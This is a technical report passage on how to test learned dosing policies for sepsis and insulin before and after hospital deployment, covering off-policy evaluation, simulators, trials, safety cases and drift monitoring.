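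Finally, the hospital can monitor outcomes once the policy is in use. Habli and colleagues argue that developers can't fully resolve safety during design and should update their assessment using evidence from clinical practice, including how the system changes what clinicians do. Monitoring can detect hazards that nobody listed, but only after they have harmed patients. Suppose the rate of serious fluid overload rises from 10% to 15% after the policy is introduced. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the hospital would need to compare about 680 patients treated before the policy with 680 treated under it. By then, about 34 more patients would have been harmed than at the old rate. Reviewing individual cases and tracking total fluid can give earlier warnings, though neither would show that the policy caused the harm.

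## Testing a policy against its specification

Before a hospital uses a policy, the team should run the tests that put nobody at risk. Software can count the policy's dangerous recommendations on past records, and statistical methods can estimate from the same records how patients would have fared on its doses. A simulator can test how the policy handles the consequences of its own decisions. Only a trial shows what happens to real patients. Zhao calls this progression an evidence ladder, in which later tests depend on earlier ones but don't replace them. For example, a trial of 200 patients would probably miss a dangerous dose that the policy recommends for one patient in 1,000.

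### Counting dangerous recommendations

Software counts dangerous recommendations by running the policy on each state in a past patient's record and checking the recommended dose against the requirement. If the requirement concerns only the dose, the check doesn't require estimating what would have happened to the patient.

After retraining, Jia and colleagues' policy still made large dose jumps in 170 of 2,160 test patients. Suppose a later version makes none. If it would make a jump in a proportion p of all such patients, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

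p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a policy makes no dangerous recommendations for 2,160 test patients, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such recommendations is about 0.14%, or one patient in 720. At that rate, hospitals that treat 7,200 such patients a year could see ten dangerous recommendations annually. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without an event. For a subgroup that makes up 5% of the test set (108 patients), the bound is 2.7% even if no events occur.

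The team should count patients as well as decisions. Festor and colleagues used a test that treats every decision as independent to compare the AI Clinician with doctors. But a patient whose blood pressure stays at 50 mm Hg for five steps contributes five very similar decisions. If each patient contributed ten identical decisions, the true margin of error would be about three times the calculated one.

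Test results also depend on which hospital the patients come from. Jia and colleagues drew their test patients from the same database as their training patients. Zhao warns that random splits of this kind hide differences between institutions and changes in practice over time, and recommends testing on patients from other sites and later years.

Even a very large count has another limit, because the records contain only patient states that arose under doctors' treatment. If the policy had started norepinephrine earlier, the patient's condition four hours later would have been different. The count therefore shows what the policy recommends when it takes over from a doctor at each step, which may differ from what it recommends after treating the patient for a day.

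### Estimating outcomes by importance weighting

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how patients would have fared if the policy had chosen every dose. A common method, importance weighting, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the policy would have. For a patient with T steps, the weight is:

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / b(a_T | s_T)]

Here π is the policy's probability of choosing the recorded dose, and b is the estimated probability that doctors would choose it in that state.

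In a hypothetical record of 100 similar patients who each needed one decision, doctors gave 80 a low dose and 20 a high dose, and 16 of the 20 survived. If the policy always recommends the high dose, each patient on the low dose has a weight of zero, and each patient on the high dose has a weight of 1/0.20 = 5. The 16 survivors then count as 80, so estimated survival under the policy is 80%. This is a fair estimate if the doctors chose between the doses for reasons in the record. If they gave the high dose to patients who looked stronger at the bedside in ways the record doesn't show, the estimate is too high.

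Longer courses of treatment leave little data for evaluating a policy. Suppose a policy recommends a single dose at each step and has an independent 80% chance of matching the doctor's decision each time. The chance that all 18 decisions match is 0.8¹⁸, or about 1.8%, so only about 39 of 2,160 patients would have a weight above zero. If eight of those 39 died, the 95% confidence interval for mortality would run from about 11% to 36%, even if those patients were weighted equally. At 55% agreement, the expected number of complete matches is less than one.

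Real decisions are not independent. The treatment of patients who need little of it may match the policy throughout, so there are more matches, but most are mild cases. The weights are meant to correct for this, but they can't make up for severe cases missing from the records.

Unequal weights reduce the evidence further. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². If 38 matching patients each have a weight of 1 and a 39th has a weight of 20, the estimate is about as reliable as one from eight equally weighted patients.

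Several methods can make the estimates steadier. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which reduces the variation but introduces some bias. Another method predicts outcomes with a model of how patients respond, so its accuracy depends on that model. Doubly robust methods combine a model with importance weights and can still be accurate when one of them is wrong. Zhao recommends reporting several estimators, the effective sample size and simple clinical baselines. Agreement between estimators provides only limited reassurance, because the same unrecorded bedside sign could bias them all.

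Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value adds another error, because that estimate is likely to be too high. Komorowski and colleagues selected the AI Clinician from 500 versions by its estimated value on held-out patients. If 500 policies were equally good and their estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest estimate would be about 15 points too high. The team avoided this bias in their main comparison by using a second database that they had not used to choose the policy. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, say that earlier work often used strategies that may produce overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations, and propose a standard pipeline for training and testing.

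### Reading the AI Clinician's estimated values

Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with a 30-point penalty for unsafe decisions and estimated the value of each policy. The table converts two of these values to survival rates, assuming a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death and ignoring discounting. The retrained policy's value also includes penalties, so it can't be converted in the same way.

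| | Median estimated value | Middle half of the estimates | Implied survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 99.5 | 99.5 to 99.5 | 99.75% |
| Retrained policy | 90 | 89.2 to 90 | Depends on the penalties |
| Doctors | 0 | −1.5 to 0.6 | 50% |

On that scale, the original policy would cut deaths from one patient in two to one in 400. No change in fluid and vasopressor doses could plausibly do that. Discounting makes an average of 99.5 even harder to explain, because with a factor of 0.99, survival at the end of an 18-step record is worth only 84 at the first decision. The average could reach 99.5 only if most records had a single step. Either the reward had a different scale or the estimates are badly wrong.

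Festor and colleagues repeated the estimate on 2,000 random resamples of the data, and at least the middle half of the results for the original policy were 99.5. This narrow range is not reassuring, because it could occur if a few survivors carried almost all the weight. Most resamples would include some of them and give nearly the same answer. Resampling measures variation within the records and can't show that they contain too few relevant patients.

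The two policies were scored under different rewards, so the fall from 99.5 to 90 doesn't show that retraining made treatment worse. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the added penalties should lower the estimated value. The retrained policy made unsafe recommendations in 1.9% of decisions, or about 0.35 per patient over 18 steps. At 30 points each, these would subtract roughly 10 points, slightly more than the observed difference. The penalties could explain the whole fall, but they could also hide a change in survival of a percentage point or two.

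The team could compare the policies by scoring all three on survival alone and reporting unsafe decisions separately. The same caution applies to medR's percentage gains.

Using the training reward as the test can also make the result circular. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TECM*, trained a policy for giving heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, to surgical patients with sepsis. They rewarded decreases in a smoothed version of the SOFA score, then used the same score to label doctors' treatment as good or bad. Their text defines a step as good only if the score improves, but their formula also includes steps where it stays the same, so a completely stable patient's treatment could be labelled all good or all bad depending on which definition is used. They report that the best policy reduced mortality from 1.83% to 0.74%, but they estimated this from past records and did not use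 the policy to treat any patients.

### Simulators and stress tests

A simulator addresses the problem of unvisited states because the policy's own doses determine what happens next. Testers can also simulate rare emergencies as often as they like. But a policy may be safe in a simulator only because it exploits the simulator's errors, so the team has to check the simulator against real patients first.

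Wang and colleagues built each MedGym simulator from a single patient's record. If that patient never received more than 0.20 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, the simulated response to 0.80 µg/kg/min comes from built-in equations and extrapolation.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained an insulin policy on a simulator built from the records of hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The simulator's glucose predictions differed from real measurements by an average of 2.13 mmol/L in the internal test and 2.28 mmol/L in records from other hospitals. Both errors are more than a third of the width of the target range, which runs from 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L. Testing the policy on the same simulator would repeat any error that had shaped its training, so a separately built simulator would be a better test.

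A simulator can also test the evaluation method. The team can generate artificial records, hide some information from the estimator and check whether its estimate of a policy's outcome matches the outcome in the simulator. If the estimator fails this test, the team has little reason to trust it on a real dataset of the same size.

Stress tests deliberately change the conditions under which a policy is evaluated. Zhao recommends varying the outcome definition, the patient mix, the available resources and the assumed strength of unrecorded causes. The tests should produce a statement of the conditions in which the policy remains acceptable, which can become part of the policy's instructions for use.

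Testing a policy in another hospital can change the result considerably. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes an insulin policy trained on 5,228 patients. In the internal test, the policy's estimated reward exceeded the clinicians' by 1.29 points. Among 649 patients in an external dataset, the advantage was 0.39 points, so a team that relied on the internal result would have expected more than three times the benefit.

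### The vasopressin study

The most extensive retrospective test of a learned sepsis policy concerns vasopressin, a drug doctors add when norepinephrine alone is not enough. Kalimouttou and colleagues trained a policy to decide each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start it. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, mean arterial pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose.

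"Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock" trained and selected its policy on records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. It tested the policy on 628 more patients from those hospitals and on three external datasets, which together covered 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals. In the external datasets, the policy recommended vasopressin much more often than doctors gave it.

| At the start of vasopressin | Doctors | Learned rule |
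|---|---|---|
| Patients who start it | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score | 9 | 7 |

The rule's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' under weighted importance sampling (95% interval 15 to 52). In the smaller Californian test group, the difference was 15 points (−48 to 129), so even its direction is uncertain. Kalimouttou and colleagues also estimated the difference for each component of the reward, and all five estimates favoured the rule. Separate estimates are more informative than one combined score, in which a large gain in blood pressure could hide worse survival.

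They then compared deaths when doctors' decisions matched the rule with deaths when they did not, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. An odds ratio below 1 means the odds of death were lower when the decisions matched.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death in hospital (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Pittsburgh hospitals, with hospital and unit features added | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
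| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps | Not statistically significant |
| Equal weights for all parts of the reward | Not statistically significant |

The last row matters most for specification because it shows that the evidence for a benefit depends partly on how the designers weighted the reward. One component of the reward may favour vasopressin directly. It seems intended to reward lower norepinephrine doses, and adding vasopressin usually lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so it would favour starting vasopressin even if survival stayed the same. The discount result is less surprising. With one-hour steps, a factor of 0.95 halves the weight of a reward after about 14 hours, compared with 69 hours for 0.99, so the altered policy gives little weight to later deaths.

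Kalimouttou and colleagues examined confounding more thoroughly than most researchers in this field. They calculated an E-value of 1.46, which means an unrecorded cause could explain the result if it were associated with both matching the rule and survival by a risk ratio of at least 1.46. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.27 would be enough to extend the confidence interval to include no effect. The records omitted the source of infection and when doctors treated it, for example by draining an abscess, and either could plausibly have associations that strong.

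They also ran tests in which no effect should appear. In one, they checked whether matching the rule predicted death in odd rather than even hours. The odds ratio was 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44), which is compatible with no effect. But on a logarithmic scale, the estimate is about three-quarters as far from 1 as the main result, so this check was not precise enough to rule out substantial bias.

The simple rules used for comparison were also weak baselines. One started vasopressin only above 0.7 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, although guidelines suggest considering it at low to moderate doses. Comparing the learned policy with a rule that started vasopressin at about 0.20 µg/kg/min, the policy's median, would show whether the other patient data added anything. Kalimouttou and colleagues conclude that the policy needs randomised trials before bedside use.

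### Trials with patients

Before a trial, a hospital can run the policy on live data without showing anyone its advice. This exposes late laboratory results, wrong units and missing values that a cleaned research database may hide. This test can't show how the advice changes treatment, which is why the simulation with 38 doctors was useful.

Most published policies haven't reached this stage. For example, Zhang, Liang and colleagues developed a steroid-dosing policy on one database of past records and tested it on another (*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, August 2026).

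Research on insulin has gone further, to tests with patients. Wang and colleagues first compared their insulin policy with 15 doctors on the records of 40 patients, measuring error against doses agreed by an expert panel. The policy's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. They then used the policy to help treat 16 hospital patients. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had a severe low-glucose episode.

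This feasibility test had no control group, so it can't show that the policy caused the improvement. Patients in hospital for poorly controlled diabetes would probably improve under any attentive treatment. None of the 16 patients had a severe episode, but the true rate could still be as high as 17%.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals. The paper describes the system as AI-based but doesn't identify it as reinforcement learning, so the trial is evidence about learned dosing more generally. For five days, one group received doses that the system recommended and a doctor confirmed each morning. Senior specialists chose the doses for the other group.

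Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). The trial met its aim of showing that the system was no more than 6 points worse than the specialists, but it did not show that the system was better. Neither group had a severe low-glucose episode, but with 75 patients in the AI group, a rate of up to 3.9% remains plausible.

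Doctors accepted 752 of the 760 recommendations, so the trial tested the system's doses almost directly. It provides much less evidence on whether doctors would catch a bad dose. The trial also excluded patients with severe infections or severe heart, liver or kidney disease, who would be common in a sepsis trial.

A trial in septic shock would have to be much larger, because its main outcome would probably be death. If 40% of patients die under usual care and the policy reduces this to 36%, the trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Advice about one patient may also influence how a doctor treats the next patient in the usual-care group, which would make a difference between the groups harder to detect. Randomising whole hospital units would reduce this problem but require more patients.

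The team should record each initial dose, recommendation and final dose, and how long the doctor took to respond. If mortality doesn't change, these records can show whether the advice was no better than usual care or whether the doctors ignored it.

### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. England's digital clinical safety standards require one for health IT systems. Jia and colleagues built their safety case from two linked bow-tie diagrams and a goal structure.

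A bow-tie diagram puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers against each cause are drawn between it and the event. In one diagram, the event is a recommendation for a sharp dose change, and the causes are the five possible faults in the model's design. In the other, the event is a sudden change in the dose the patient receives, and the bad recommendation is one cause, along with others such as a kinked line.

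The goal structure sets out the argument as a tree. The top claim is that the risks of giving fluids and vasopressors are controlled. The claim below it is about vasopressors, the next is about sudden dose changes, and the one after that is that six barriers against these changes are diverse and effective.

| Barrier | Support in the argument |
|---|---|
| Clinicians and training | Existing practice, such as nurses consulting the doctor about a worrying dose |
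| Infusion pump | Existing equipment, including its alarm |
| Evaluation | Counts of large dose changes by doctors and by both versions of the policy |
| Model design | Descriptions of how the team met requirements R1 to R4 |
| Data preparation | Selection of patients by the Sepsis-3 definition and correction of extreme values |
| Interpretability | A ranking of the patient features that predict the policy's advice |

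Setting out the argument this way makes its gaps easier to find. Much of the support for the model-design barrier describes what the team did, such as adding a penalty to the cost function, but only the evaluation shows whether dangerous recommendations became less common. A safety case should therefore link each design measure to a test that could have shown that the measure did not work.

The interpretability evidence doesn't fit its claim well either. To rank the features, Jia and colleagues trained a simpler model to predict whether the policy would recommend any vasopressor, regardless of dose. The ranking shows that the policy relies on sensible measurements such as SOFA and blood pressure, but it can't help a doctor recognise a jump in dose from 0.04 to 0.786 µg/kg/min.

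The published argument covers one of the six vasopressor hazards and leaves the other five, and all fluid hazards, for later. This is reasonable for a demonstration of the method, but a hospital could not use the argument to support the top claim until someone had completed the missing parts.

### Linking each hazard to its evidence

A traceability table brings the specification and the test results together. This one uses examples from the sepsis and insulin studies.

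| Hazard | Requirement | Reward term or limit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change in vasopressor dose | Large changes are about as rare as under doctors | Penalty for changes above 0.75 µg/kg/min | Jia and colleagues counted affected patients among 2,160 held-out records | 8%, compared with 3% for doctors |
| Clear underdosing or overdosing | Fewer unsafe decisions in four defined scenarios | 30-point penalty | Festor and colleagues counted decisions in the training data | 1.9%, compared with 2.2% for doctors; no held-out result |
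| High lactate during treatment | Lactate stays below 4.0 mmol/L | Expected-cost limit | Wang and colleagues ran MedGym's population policies on 70 simulated patients | Below the limit 89% of the time on average |
| Low glucose from too much insulin | Glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL | Shield that forecasts glucose | Kwon and colleagues tested policies on simulated patients | Low-glucose events fell from 12.4% to 5.5% for one algorithm |
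| A doctor accepts unsafe advice | The doctor stops it | None; depends on the doctor's review | Researchers showed 38 doctors scripted advice in a simulated ward | Doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations |

The team must decide explicitly whether each result meets the requirement. The table also shows which tests to repeat after a change. For example, if the team alters the dose bands, it must repeat the count of sudden changes, and if it redesigns the screen, it must repeat the test with doctors.

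### What should trigger revision after deployment

The safety case applies only to the policy, hospital and workflow that the team tested. According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, changes in documentation, treatment, patient mix or monitoring equipment can degrade a model over time, a problem known as drift. Zhao recommends monitoring the policy's choices, patient outcomes, overrides and data quality, with separate results for different patient groups.

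Jia and colleagues suggest testing whether deaths from sepsis have changed significantly. This test is necessary but slow. A hospital with 200 patients a month and 40% mortality would need about a year of data from before deployment and another year from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 44%.

Counts of dangerous recommendations give an earlier warning. Suppose the policy is allowed to recommend a sharp change for at most 4% of patients, or eight out of 200 in a month. An alarm set to sound at 15 patients would go off in about 1.5% of months if the true rate were 4%, and in nearly two-thirds of months if the rate doubled to 8%.

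Several other events should also trigger a review:

- An unjustified dose change reaches a patient. The hospital should suspend that kind of recommendation immediately, without waiting for a statistical pattern.
- The rate at which doctors accept the advice changes sharply. A fall may mean that the advice has become worse, while a rise to almost 100% may mean that doctors have stopped checking it.
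- Missing or late data become more common, or more patients fall outside the range that the training records covered.
- The hospital changes its laboratory equipment, infusion pumps, staffing or treatment guidelines.
- Anyone proposes using the policy for a new patient group or giving it direct control of a pump.

The team should keep an earlier approved version of the policy ready for use. Staff also need to be able to continue treatment without either version.

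When a policy is retrained on new records, its earlier version will have influenced the doses in them. If doctors followed its advice to use less fluid, the new records will include fewer patients who received more, so the next version will have less evidence that more fluid could help. Recording what the doctor intended before seeing the advice preserves some information about how doctors treat patients without it. The team should treat the retrained policy as a new one and repeat the tests, because two versions with similar average results can recommend different doses for the same patient.
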